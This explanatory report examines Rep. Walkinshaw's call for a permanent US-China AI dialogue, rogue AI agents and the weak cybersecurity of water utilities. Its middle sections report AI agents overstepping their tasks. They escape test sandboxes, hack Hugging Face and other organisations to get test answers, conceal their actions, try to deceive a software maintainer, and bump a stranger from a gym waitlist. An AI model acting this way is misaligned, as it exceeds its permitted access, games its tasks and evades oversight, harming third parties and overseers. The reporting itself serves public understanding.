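# Rep. James Walkinshaw's call for a permanent US-China dialogue on AI

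## What Walkinshaw said and the argument behind it

On Thursday 5 November 2026, James Walkinshaw, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives from northern Virginia, called for a "permanent, serious" dialogue with China on artificial intelligence. He said that China's ruling Communist Party has no more wish than Americans do to see "rogue AI agents hacking their systems and their water authorities". An AI agent carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as running code or using accounts. It is rogue when it takes harmful actions that nobody in charge of it intended. Walkinshaw will be in the majority when the next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, because Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections two days before he spoke.

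Robles and DiMolfetta (2026) reported the remark on Friday 6 November in *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*, written for Nextgov/FCW, a trade publication that covers the federal government. Its sister publication Defense One ran the story within the hour as *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI* (DiMolfetta and Robles, 2026), and the phrase "permanent, serious" comes from that headline. The same two reporters wrote both versions around the same quotation, so the two articles don't independently confirm the remark.

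By then, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had already agreed at a White House summit in late September to a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general), and the administration expected a first meeting in November, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Walkinshaw was therefore asking for something more specific than a start to talks. The two adjectives in his proposal matter most, especially "permanent".

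### A lawmaker known for federal technology

From 2009 to 2019, Walkinshaw was chief of staff to Gerry Connolly, the Democrat who held the House seat before him. He then served on the Board of Supervisors of Fairfax County, in the Washington suburbs. Connolly died in May 2025, and Walkinshaw won the special election to succeed him that September by about 50 percentage points. He won a second term on 3 November 2026. He had been in the House for less than fourteen months when he spoke about China.

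A Nextgov/FCW headline nonetheless called him a "top tech lawmaker", mostly because of what he inherited from Connolly. Nearly 16% of employed residents in his district work for the federal government, as FedScoop noted before his election, and Connolly had specialised in the government's computers. Connolly co-wrote the Federal IT Acquisition Reform Act (FITARA), a 2014 law that gave agencies' chief information officers more authority over what their agencies buy. The law led to a scorecard on which the House Oversight Committee graded the 24 largest agencies' handling of information technology twice a year. The committee also questioned officials about the grades. The Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, credits the law with $31.4 billion in savings, according to MeriTalk's *Reps. Walkinshaw, Subramanyam Look to Modernize FITARA, FedRAMP*. The committee's Republican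 majority dropped the scorecard in 2023. Connolly kept issuing scorecards independently until September 2024, and nobody has issued one since.

Walkinshaw wants to bring back the FITARA scorecard and add grades for how agencies adopt AI and how well they defend their networks. Wakeman (2026) described this in *Walkinshaw wants congressional oversight to include FITARA reboot* as part of rebuilding the government after DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive. Walkinshaw has also addressed FedRAMP, the programme that vets the security of cloud services before agencies use them. Its legal authority expires at the end of fiscal year 2027. In July 2026, he argued that Congress should judge the programme by how easily agencies can adopt secure services rather than how many certificates it issues (MeriTalk, *Walkinshaw Eyes FedRAMP Reauthorization to Build on 20x Reforms*).

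His committee work relates more closely to his China remark. A House hearing record lists him among the Democrats on the Homeland Security Committee, where he has dealt with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps utilities and local governments defend their networks. In June 2026, he and Republican Don Bacon of Nebraska introduced a bill that would require the Department of Homeland Security to report on gaps in its own event logs, which investigators use to reconstruct break-ins.

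Until November, Walkinshaw's recorded worries about AI itself were fairly practical. A House subcommittee roundtable on AI in April 2026 turned to existential fears, but the Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) attributes to Walkinshaw the concern that federal workers might be feeding sensitive government data to chatbots. The priorities he gave MeriTalk after the midterms were similar: the scorecard, FedRAMP, a fund for replacing old systems, and the rebuilding of CISA. They did not include talks with China. His background therefore lends some authority to a claim about how easily an attacker can get into an American public body, but less to a claim about what the leadership in Beijing wants.

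### What he had said about China before

As a candidate in 2025, Walkinshaw agreed with Trump that China competed unfairly in trade but objected to the tariffs. He made his fullest statement on Chinese technology on 17 March 2026, at a Homeland Security hearing on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of AI models, and Unitree, a Chinese robot maker. Republicans at the hearing treated both companies as threats. In the House Homeland Security Committee's *Rep. Fong Delivers Opening Statement in Hearing on Threats Posed by PRC* (2026), Fong accuses DeepSeek of stealing from American companies and warns that Chinese authorities can demand the data users give it.

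Walkinshaw (2026), in *DeepSeek and Unitree Robotics*, shared that view of Beijing and used it to criticise the White House. He told the subcommittee that China uses industrial policy to reshape the world order and that its laws enlist private companies to serve the state. He called the resulting "military-civil fusion" a serious threat to American security. He listed China, Russia and Iran as adversaries that bring their conflicts onto American soil through computer networks, and said China was far more capable of this than Iran, whose sympathisers had just disrupted the medical device maker Stryker. Meanwhile, CISA had lost nearly a third of its staff.

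Walkinshaw's sharpest words were about the administration's decision to allow exports to China of Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI processor. He likened it to giving a rival driver fuel that adds ten miles an hour when the rival means to "leave you in the dust and then crush you". He did not mention talks with Beijing, on AI or any other subject, in the statement.

Two months later, at a forum in Washington on 21 May where he appeared with Bacon, he spoke about AI and infrastructure together, again without mentioning diplomacy. He argued that advanced AI lets smaller and poorer groups mount sophisticated attacks on "soft targets", by which he meant infrastructure operators and state and local governments. For defence, according to MeriTalk, he proposed that CISA get good tools to small organisations and that the government deploy the best models faster than attackers can.

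Walkinshaw's November remark describes a different danger from his earlier ones. In March the danger was the Chinese state, and in May it was people with AI tools. In November it was software that nobody was directing, with the Chinese state as another potential victim. The remedy changed too, since a country can improve its security and tighten export rules alone, but a dialogue needs both countries. The remark doesn't imply that his view of Beijing changed. It credits the Communist Party only with self-interest, and a government set on winning a technology race still has pumps and reservoirs to protect. It also takes back none of the case against selling chips. The fairest reading is that the remark adds to a hawkish record, and that he has not yet had to reconcile it with the rest.

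On 18 September, before the summit, 29 House Democrats had already asked the Secretary of State and the Treasury Secretary for a "sustained and substantive" dialogue, arguing that both countries are vulnerable to the same AI risks, according to Anews' *US House Democrats urge Trump administration for AI diplomacy with China* (2026). Walkinshaw's argument is more concrete. He names a kind of machine and a kind of victim, so his claim can be checked.

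### Agents, controllers and kinds of diplomacy

A chatbot asked how to update a server writes instructions for a person to follow. An AI agent told to update the server logs in, runs the commands, reads the error messages and tries again, with little step-by-step human direction. This freedom to act makes agents useful, but it is also why people worry about them.

"Rogue" is often used too loosely. It should describe only an agent that does something nobody in charge of it wanted. For example, a company might set an agent to look for weaknesses in the company's own network, and the agent might follow a connection into a supplier's system and shut something down there. If a criminal tells an agent to break into a town's waterworks and it does, the agent has done what its user wanted, and the case is an ordinary crime with a new tool. The attackers Walkinshaw described in May are like this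 criminal.

Other people in the debate make a similar distinction. According to Yeni Şafak, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed uncontrollable autonomous agents separately from the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wrote of "recent rogue AI incidents" in a report about humans losing control of the most advanced models. CBS News' *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place"* summarises a late November interview in which Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, spoke of an attack that bots had carried out without human intervention.

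Walkinshaw's argument depends on this distinction. If an agent acts against the wishes of everyone responsible for it, no government wanted the result, and it is at least plausible that all governments would like to prevent it. But when a person directs the attack, that person wanted the result and may work for one of the two governments in the dialogue.

"Water authorities" are utilities that supply drinking water or treat wastewater. A utility has office computers for billing and email, and an intruder there can steal records or demand a ransom. The water itself depends on industrial controllers, small computers that open valves, run pumps and dose chemicals. A controller repeatedly compares a sensor reading, such as the chlorine level in a pipe, with a target set by an engineer, and speeds up or slows down a dosing pump until the two match. Anyone or anything that can change the target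 or falsify the reading can change what comes out of the tap without physical access to the plant. An intrusion that reaches the controllers is therefore far more serious than one that stops at the billing system.

In a diplomatic dialogue, officials meet, usually on a schedule, to compare views and perhaps work out common rules. Neither side has to do anything beyond attending. A hotline is an emergency line that one government can use to quickly tell another what has happened or ask what is going on. The September summit produced both the dialogue and a separate hotline for AI incidents.

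Ro Khanna, the California Democrat who is his party's senior member on the House committee on competition with China, has outlined a binding treaty on AI. According to EdexLive's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI*, it would halt work worldwide on self-improving AI and on AI that exceeds human capabilities, require kill switches and audits, and let each side verify the other's compliance. Khanna concedes that no comprehensive treaty will come soon under Trump. Walkinshaw's proposal would commit both governments to much less, but without obligations or inspections, its value depends entirely on what the officials do with their meetings.

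"Permanent" can reasonably mean that the talks have a standing mandate, regular meetings and assigned staff, and that they continue through changes of leader and disputes over other issues. A summit agreement with one scheduled meeting does not yet meet that standard.

### The argument in four steps

Laid out in full, the reasoning from rogue agents to a permanent dialogue looks like this:

1. Rogue AI agents can do serious damage to essential systems, water utilities among them.

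2. The Chinese government fears this too.

3. Talks between the two governments can reduce the danger.

4. Only lasting talks will do; a summit or a short round of meetings will not.

Walkinshaw stated one of these outright, that Beijing shares the fear. He assumed that rogue agents can do the damage, since otherwise there would be little to fear. By using the word "permanent", he came close to saying that only lasting talks will do, but he gave no reason for this in the quotation. The largest gap is that he didn't explain there how talks would make anyone's waterworks safer, and without an answer to that the proposal has no point.

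The claim that the Communist Party wants rogue agents in its water systems no more than "we" do is also weaker than it sounds. A government can want to avoid a danger and still do little about it, as when governments underfund their levees for decades. For talks to make progress, the Chinese leadership would have to consider the danger serious enough to give something up, whether secrecy about its own incidents or some speed in building AI. The comparison with "we" does not settle whether it would, because it is unclear how high a priority the danger is for the American government. CBS News describes Trump as opposed to guardrails on AI because he wants to win the race with China. Both governments could want to keep rogue agents out of their water systems and still go on racing.

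Fear on both sides, however strong, is a reason to cooperate only if each country's safety depends partly on what happens inside the other. Otherwise, each could protect itself without talking to the other. That dependence is plausible, because networks and models cross borders. Khanna complains, in EdexLive's report, that anyone can download China's models and that these have far fewer constraints than American ones. But if the danger to an American utility came mainly from American agents and poor American defences, the programme that Walkinshaw set out in May would do more good than any meeting with Chinese officials. He evidently wants both, since rebuilding CISA remained on his list after the election.

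The pace of change in AI is one reason to make the dialogue permanent. Without that reason, a sceptic could accept the rest of the argument and still think it enough for the two governments to agree once on how to warn each other and test a hotline. Walkinshaw mentioned the pace of change in May, in another context, when he said that keeping ahead of attackers would be a challenge with "whatever the most advanced model of the week is". If the systems change that fast, an understanding about what counts as a dangerous incident, or about which safeguards an agent should have, will soon go out of date, and officials will have to keep revising it. That is a reason for regular meetings with the same technical staff, though it does not show that either government would keep sending them.

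## Rogue AI agents and the exposure of water utilities

Walkinshaw assumed that a rogue agent could get into a water authority's systems. That would require agents that break into outside systems without anyone telling them to, and water utilities with security too weak to keep them out. There is plenty of evidence from 2026 for both conditions, but nobody has yet publicly reported a rogue agent inside a water utility's systems.

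News coverage of the year's incidents tends not to distinguish attacks that a person ordered from those that nobody ordered. If a person directs an agent to attack a victim, the attack is not rogue, however much of the work the agent does. In other cases, a person gives an agent a legitimate task, and the agent breaks into a system while carrying it out. An agent could also, in principle, keep running with nobody able to stop it.

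### Attacks that people order

The incident closest to Walkinshaw's example was a crime of this kind. Between December 2025 and February 2026, unidentified attackers broke into the office network of a municipal water and drainage utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico. The industrial security company Dragos studied about 350 files and other traces of the attack. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack*, the attackers used Anthropic's Claude to plan the break-in and to write and deploy their tools, and OpenAI's GPT models mostly to sort through what they had collected. The attackers then tried and failed to reach the systems that run the water supply.

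Dragos found that Claude had on its own identified a gateway to the control systems as a potentially critical target and looked for a route to it, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*. The attackers had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment and apparently had no experience with it, so the model seems to have steered them towards the control systems. Still, they were breaking into whatever they could across the Mexican government, and nothing suggests that they objected to this target. Dragos saw only familiar techniques in the attack, carried out faster.

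*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, listed 289 reported attacks involving AI between January 2023 and mid-November 2026. Of these, 177 came in 2026, compared with 80 in all of 2025. AI only assisted a human in 197 of the attacks, ran 67 semi-autonomously, and ran 25 on its own. The database counts published reports, so part of the rise may reflect growing attention, and only 57 entries rest on two or more independent publishers. The categories describe how much of the work the AI did, so a human may have ordered even the attacks that AI ran on its own.

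An August case shows how easily an autonomous attack can be confused with a rogue one. Furze's *Rogue AI* cites a Financial Times report on an attack against a government, which the security firm Dream described as the first of its kind to run autonomously from start to finish. Over four days, up to eight agents working in parallel compromised 85 government accounts and accessed more than 2,500 personnel records. But someone had built the system by combining two freely available agent frameworks, and presumably someone also directed it at the government, in which case it was not rogue.

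The autumn's two best-known official warnings also concern people using AI, so they are not evidence of rogue agents. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. It called the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, according to CyberScoop, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported.

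### Agents that overstep their task

The best-documented rogue AI incident of 2026 began while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. The company ran GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model with relaxed safeguards in a "sandbox", a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to The Indian Express' *Did OpenAI's AI agents go 'rogue'?* (2026), the agents could reach only an internal store of software packages.

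They turned that store into a message board. Two nonprofits that later investigated, METR and Redwood Research, found about 1,200 agents exchanging 70,000 messages in a week, according to *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026). The agents also got onto the internet. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently because its servers might hold the answers to the test. The attack ran from 8 to 13 July, and the agents executed their own code on 41 of the production "workers" that serve Hugging Face's datasets, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. *From chatbots to hackers* (Sharma, 2026) reports that they gained full control of one system and reached some private information.

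Hugging Face took days to notice the intrusion and called the FBI. OpenAI took even longer to realise that the attackers were its own agents, and it disclosed its role on 21 July. It later conceded that warning signs in the preceding weeks could have prompted an earlier response. In a further report on 26 August, OpenAI said that agents had also broken into its own systems and had sometimes tried to conceal their actions, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026). Nobody at the company had asked the agents to do any of this; their assigned task was to pass the exercises.

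OpenAI's disclosure sent other developers back through their own records. By 24 October, Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) ran to ten entries. The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents target obscure sites, Anthropic reveals 4th hacking incident* (2026) covers a case that Anthropic missed in its first review, and Scientific American describes one from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models. The main cases from security testing, apart from Hugging Face, are these:

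| Model and date | Task | What it did, and the harm | How it came to light | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic), January 2026 | A "capture the flag" hacking exercise | Made the exercise unsolvable by its own mistake, looked for other routes and gained access to real systems | Anthropic's second look at its records, in September | The Indian Express |
| Gemini (Google), May 2026 | A test of hacking ability | Got into three companies, guessing passwords at one and finding login details in public at the others | Questions from The Wall Street Journal; Google confirmed it in September | Associated Press |
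| Claude models (Anthropic), disclosed July 2026 | Capture-the-flag exercises | Gained access to the production systems of three organisations | Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs | Sharma |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta), disclosed August 2026 | A security test | Broke into another company and changed its internal systems | A report in The Information, which Meta confirmed | Tom's Guide |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic), July 2026 | Retrieve data from a simulated network | Tried to trick a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code; the maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm | AISI's own report on its test | Scientific American |

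The list overstates the number of separate failures. The Associated Press reports that a testing company called Irregular ran the tests in which the Google and Meta models escaped, and that Irregular attributed Meta's case to a fault Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Tom's Guide traces the Google, Meta and Anthropic incidents to misconfigured test environments left connected to the internet. Big Technology's *Here's Everything OpenAI's Bots (And Others) Have Hacked Or Considered Hacking* notes that the testers in Meta's case had also given the model the name of a real company instead of a fictional one. Anthropic's models had been told they had no internet access, and Furze thinks it was reasonable for them to treat the live systems they encountered as part of the exercise. The OpenAI agents, by contrast, worked around restrictions that were in place.

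The AISI test is harder to classify. From 25 to 28 July, the institute ran 122 attempts at two hacking challenges with seven models. It had deliberately given the models internet access, and their safety filters were off, according to Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*. Ten of the attempts contained a total of 19 actions outside the intended scope, 17 of them by Mythos 5. After reading the exact instructions, which AISI had published, Schneier (2026) concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had found loopholes but broken no rules, and compared them to a genie. Anthropic's review points to a more serious problem. The company told Mythos 5 that it was on the wrong path and was dealing with real engineers, but still found it "very difficult" to turn the model away from the attack.

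The incident still counts as rogue under Schneier's reading, because the term depends on what the people in charge intended, and AISI did not intend to deceive a stranger. His reading does affect the remedy, because if agents exploit whatever their instructions fail to forbid, developers need tighter confinement and closer monitoring more than stricter instructions. An expert interviewed in PBS NewsHour's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* similarly complained that OpenAI's monitoring fell short of what the cybersecurity industry expects.

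In all these cases, people had told the agents to hack something. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) relays a New York Times report of at least four more incidents in which OpenAI's systems hacked, or tried to hack, government and university websites without instructions to do so. In one, the agent had only been working on simple data-retrieval tasks. Sharma wrote in mid-September that the episodes did not involve AI systems independently launching attacks in the wild, but this evidence, which came out later that month, makes that harder to maintain.

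Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had got into a Medicare statistics portal on 18 June. The agent reached both public and non-public files, according to Big Technology, though the Australian government said they contained no personal information. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach. The research lab Transluce found signs of failed attempts on the website of the US Education Department's civil rights office and on Library and Archives Canada, but could not confidently attribute the Canadian attempts to OpenAI. By late September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have bypassed their security controls or otherwise affected their sites.

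AI agents have also overstepped outside the laboratories. In August, an Australian man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out gym class. The agent booked classes weeks further ahead than the gym allowed, removed a stranger from a waiting list and moved its owner up a place. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls this Australia's first known autonomous AI hack. The harm was trivial, but the task had nothing to do with security and an ordinary customer had set it.

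It is hard to say how common this behaviour is. Anthropic first found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, while AISI found out-of-scope actions in ten of 122 runs that involved difficult tasks, open internet access and disabled safeguards. The rate evidently depends heavily on the conditions. Even a low rate would matter if, as Axios suggests, billions of agents are soon at work.

### Agents with no one in control

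In each of the incidents above, a company or an individual was responsible for the agent and could stop it on learning what it was doing. None involved an agent with no one in control, which would be running on computers that its makers could not reach or did not know about, with no owner able to switch it off. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, placed three of the summer's incidents at Level 2 on its scale of loss-of-control risks and stressed that no one had specifically authorised the actions.

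OpenAI could have shut down its agents at any time during the days-long attack on Hugging Face, but it had little practical control because it did not know what they were doing.

In the AISI tests, one agent left accounts and materials on a public site with instructions for reusing them, and later agents found and used them, according to the passage Schneier quotes. According to Big Technology, OpenAI disclosed in September that a research agent had escaped its sandbox and connected to an outside agent, and the company paused that part of its training. Neither case amounts to a free-running agent, though such an agent would need usable accounts and a way out of its sandbox.

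*Rogue AI Agents wreak havoc as concern grows at OpenAI* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) quotes Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, as writing that "it isn't obvious how many rogue AIs there are today". The article takes this to mean that some already exist and may be impossible to contain. Achiam's position gives his concern weight, but his uncertainty about the number is not evidence that any such AIs exist, and nobody has published an example. For Walkinshaw's argument, the rogue agents that demonstrably exist are those that overstep their bounds.

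### Why waterworks are easy to get into

Many American water systems would take far less skill to break into than Hugging Face did. The country has more than 50,000 drinking water and wastewater systems, many serving small communities, according to Compare the Cloud's *Iran-Linked Hackers Target US Water Systems Across 12 States*. Even a small town's system may include wells, a tank and several pumping stations spread over miles of countryside. Checking them remotely is cheaper than sending someone, so the industrial controllers often have a cellular modem attached.

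Many of the controllers affected in the July 2026 attacks were connected to the internet directly through a modem, with no firewall or gateway, according to *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026). A utility may not know it has such a connection. CISA warned that operators, equipment vendors and outside contractors all install these modems, and it advised even organisations with mature security programmes to check for them. If a contractor sets up the same equipment in the same way for a dozen towns, an attacker can try the same method on all of them.

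Small utilities typically lack the money and dedicated staff to fix these weaknesses in their control systems, according to comments from the security company Tenable in Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026). Some run their plants through remote-access software made for consumers. Old hardware is also a problem because a pump controller can keep working for years after its manufacturer stops issuing security updates.

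The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates drinking water, reported in 2024 that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since 2023 were violating federal law. *Iran-Linked Hackers Are Targeting America's Water Systems* (2026), from the conservative outlet RedState, reports that inspectors found unchanged default passwords, single logins shared by entire staffs, and former employees who still had access. The EPA's figure covers only the systems it inspected, so it does not establish that 70% of all American utilities are in violation, but it does show that such lapses are not rare.

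During the Biden administration, the EPA told water utilities to adopt basic cybersecurity measures, but it withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court (Sabin, 2026, *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*). The utilities therefore still rely largely on advice.

### From Aliquippa to Minnesota

Foreign hackers had been exploiting this for years. *The Iranian Cyber Threat to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cites a 2013 case in which Iranian hackers got into the systems of a small dam outside New York City, with minimal effect. The Chinese state has also gotten into water systems, including one in Guam in 2022.

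An attack in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in November 2023 brought wider attention to the exposure of water utilities. Intruders took over a controller at one of the municipal water authority's pumping stations, and the staff ran the station by hand. The attack was part of a campaign against controllers made by Unitronics, an Israeli company. TechRadar's *US government confirms Iran is behind cyberattacks on water companies* reports that US agencies and Israel's cyber directorate attributed the campaign to CyberAv3ngers, a group they tied to Iran. In January 2024, intruders made a water tank overflow in Muleshoe, Texas. A group calling itself the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn posted a video of the intrusion, and the security company Mandiant linked the group to Russian military intelligence.

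The United States has been at war with Iran since February 2026, and the attacks have grown with the conflict. On 7 April, EPA (2026) and its partner agencies warned that Iranian-affiliated hackers were disrupting equipment at drinking water and wastewater plants. The agencies' updated advisory of 22 July, FBI and CISA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), lists more manufacturers whose controllers the hackers had targeted. The attacks on Minnesota began four days after the update.

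On 26 and 27 July, intruders hit more than 30 community water systems across Minnesota, including those of Plymouth, Braham, South St. Paul and Maple Plain. Officials counted a system as "impacted" if investigators found evidence of malicious activity, whether or not anybody lost service, according to FOX 9's *Cyberattack targets 30+ water systems in Minnesota*. No city had asked residents to change how they used their drinking water.

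FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), an alert dated 30 July, describes incidents reported by utilities in at least seven states since 27 July. The attackers reached controllers over the internet and locked the operators out, so staff could no longer monitor their equipment and in some cases could no longer control it. Some utilities had flooding, and some lost water pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. At least one organisation also found changes to its controllers' programs.

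The damage depended partly on whether the controller ran a pump or only monitored it, and on whether staff could switch to manual operation. In Clayton County, near Atlanta, officials issued a brief boil-water notice after a pumping station failed overnight, according to OPB's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026). CISA mentions both boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. Sabin said in late August that the attacks had caused only limited disruption.

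The number of states with targeted water systems had grown to a dozen by 4 August, according to Axios' *Cyberattacks target water systems in at least 12 states* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran's Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) reproduces a CSIS tally with 36 attacks in Minnesota and nine in Michigan, the next highest figure it gives. CISA then said it had seen malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed water systems in July alone, the first figure a federal agency had given for the campaign, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026).

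Most who have assigned blame for the attacks blame Iran. WaterISAC, the water industry's security information-sharing group, tied the Minnesota attacks to the Iranian campaign in a memo and judged that the attackers probably wanted to cut water pressure and possibly contaminate the supply, according to WIRED's *A Leaked Memo Ties Cyberattacks on Minnesota Water Utilities to Iran* (2026). US intelligence agencies blame Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026). CyberAv3ngers claimed responsibility, though CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* warns that Iranian groups habitually amplify their attacks for effect.

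The US government's public position has been less clear. The FBI and EPA named no culprit in their July alert, and Trump said on 31 July that he didn't "think there was an Iranian cyberattack". By November, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin was telling Congress that Iranian government hackers and pro-Iran criminals had increasingly focused on water among other sectors, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran-linked cyberattacks have targeted US energy, water and financial systems*. Iran is by far the most likely culprit, and no one has suggested that an AI agent acted on its own initiative.

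AI may have played a supporting part. The FBI and EPA do not mention it in their alert, and attackers hardly needed it to reach controllers exposed to the open internet. In August, however, US officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a device that was key to the water attacks, Sabin reports. It is unclear whether the July attackers used the script. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) covers a report in which Claude was able to help hackers plan attacks on the kind of controllers that water utilities use. Attackers once had to obtain a controller or study its technical manuals first, but a model can now shorten that work considerably.

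### Whether a rogue agent could do the same

Nobody has publicly reported a rogue agent in a water utility in the United States or China. The timelines from the Associated Press and Big Technology include AI companies, government websites and a statistics portal, but no waterworks. The closest case is the attack on the Mexican utility, but people directed it. The main gap in the US record is OpenAI's list of more than 100 notified organisations, because the company has described many of the cases without naming the victims. The lack of a reported case in China is weaker evidence that none occurred, because nearly everything known about the incidents of 2026 comes from American developers, British and American investigators, or governments affected by American agents. An incident inside China could easily have happened without being made public.

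Breaking into a water utility's controller that has no password would not take a very capable agent. The Gemini model that guessed its way into a company in May had already shown about as much skill as that requires. Iran's hackers had strong reasons to choose water utilities, but it is harder to explain why an agent would. The agents that overstepped were after things that would help them finish a task, such as test answers, data or a place on a waiting list, and the controller of a pumping station offers nothing of the kind.

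Two other routes are more plausible, though both are conjecture. The first is a testing error. Developers and security firms test models against industrial equipment, and the Meta incident happened because a tester supplied a real company's name. The same mistake in an exercise about a fictional waterworks could send an agent to a real one. The second is accidental damage. An agent collecting data on water quality or reservoir levels might well try a utility's systems, as OpenAI's agents tried government websites. If it got in through a badly separated network, it could unintentionally interfere with equipment.

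A single accident of this sort would likely cause harm similar to what Minnesota and Georgia experienced: a pressure drop, a precautionary notice, and some days of running pumps by hand. That is serious for a town but well short of a national emergency. The July campaign was worrying mainly for its breadth, which came from people searching for exposed controllers across the country. Rogue agents would cause harm that broad only if something led one to do the same search, or if the same fault affected many agents at once. The second possibility is worth taking seriously after 700 agents converged on Hugging Face.

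Walkinshaw's premise therefore holds as a forecast, but it does not yet describe what has happened. The record does support his point that agents cross borders. Systems built by a San Francisco company got into an Australian government portal, and the Australian public learned of it three months later.

### What AI changes for defenders

Defenders can use the same models, but with some limits. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with leading American models, their safety guardrails blocked the request as dangerous, so the company turned to a Chinese model, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers* (2026). A guardrail can't easily distinguish someone investigating malicious code from someone planning to use it based on the text alone. In this case, guardrails meant to hinder attackers delayed the victim,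 while OpenAI's own agents were running with their safeguards relaxed.

AI developers have begun to offer infrastructure operators more help. Anthropic runs a Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which Nozomi Networks, a company that monitors industrial networks, has joined with the stated aim of helping operators use AI safely and effectively. A model that can help an attacker understand an unfamiliar controller's manual can also help a small town's only technician, and could in principle compare the program running on a pump with the correct version. The FBI and EPA recommend this check, but few small utilities have anyone with time to do it.

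Attackers can benefit from better AI models sooner than water utilities can. A hacker can start using a new model on the day it appears, while a utility needs a budget, a contractor and often a vote of the town council. Some industrial equipment can't easily be taken offline for an update because people depend on it for drinking water. Experts told House lawmakers that AI was making attacks easier to launch while the water sector remained inadequately prepared, and that the Trump administration was taking a less central role in protecting it, according to SEJ's *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Threaten Water Sector, Experts Say*. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, October 2026) called for stronger defences at large utilities and hands-on help for small ones, with federal support for both.

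The most urgent fix is to take utilities' controllers off the public internet, which requires neither AI nor China's agreement. This is CISA's first request to utilities, and the FBI and EPA add strong passwords and practice in running the plant by hand. A controller that strangers can't reach is safer from Iranian hackers, from a criminal using Claude and from an AI agent that has escaped a test environment.

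## Whether the Chinese government shares the fear

Walkinshaw made a claim about what the Chinese Communist Party wants, which outsiders can only infer. Its leaders' statements are weak evidence because they commit the leaders to little. The rules they impose on Chinese companies are better evidence, and incidents inside China would show whether the leadership has had reason to worry. His claim also has to be weighed against the American accusation that Chinese state hackers have spent years inside American infrastructure, including water utilities.

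### What Chinese leaders say

On every big occasion since the summer, Xi Jinping has said in nearly the same words that AI should stay under human control. In July 2026, he told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that it should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. He repeated this at the White House on 24 September. When he met Trump again in Shenzhen on 19 November, he repeated the phrase and asked for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

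The White House remark is the most telling of these. Before the meeting, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, which gave Xi an easy way to drop the subject. The Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026) reports that Xi still named AI first among the subjects for the two countries to discuss, and cites a US official who saw growing concern within China behind his words.

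Still, "human control" could mean almost anything. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Chinese government, in its own account of the September talks, said the two sides could jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, and misuse is something people do. After Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision AI makes (Rediff, 2026). None of these statements specifically mentions agents or utilities.

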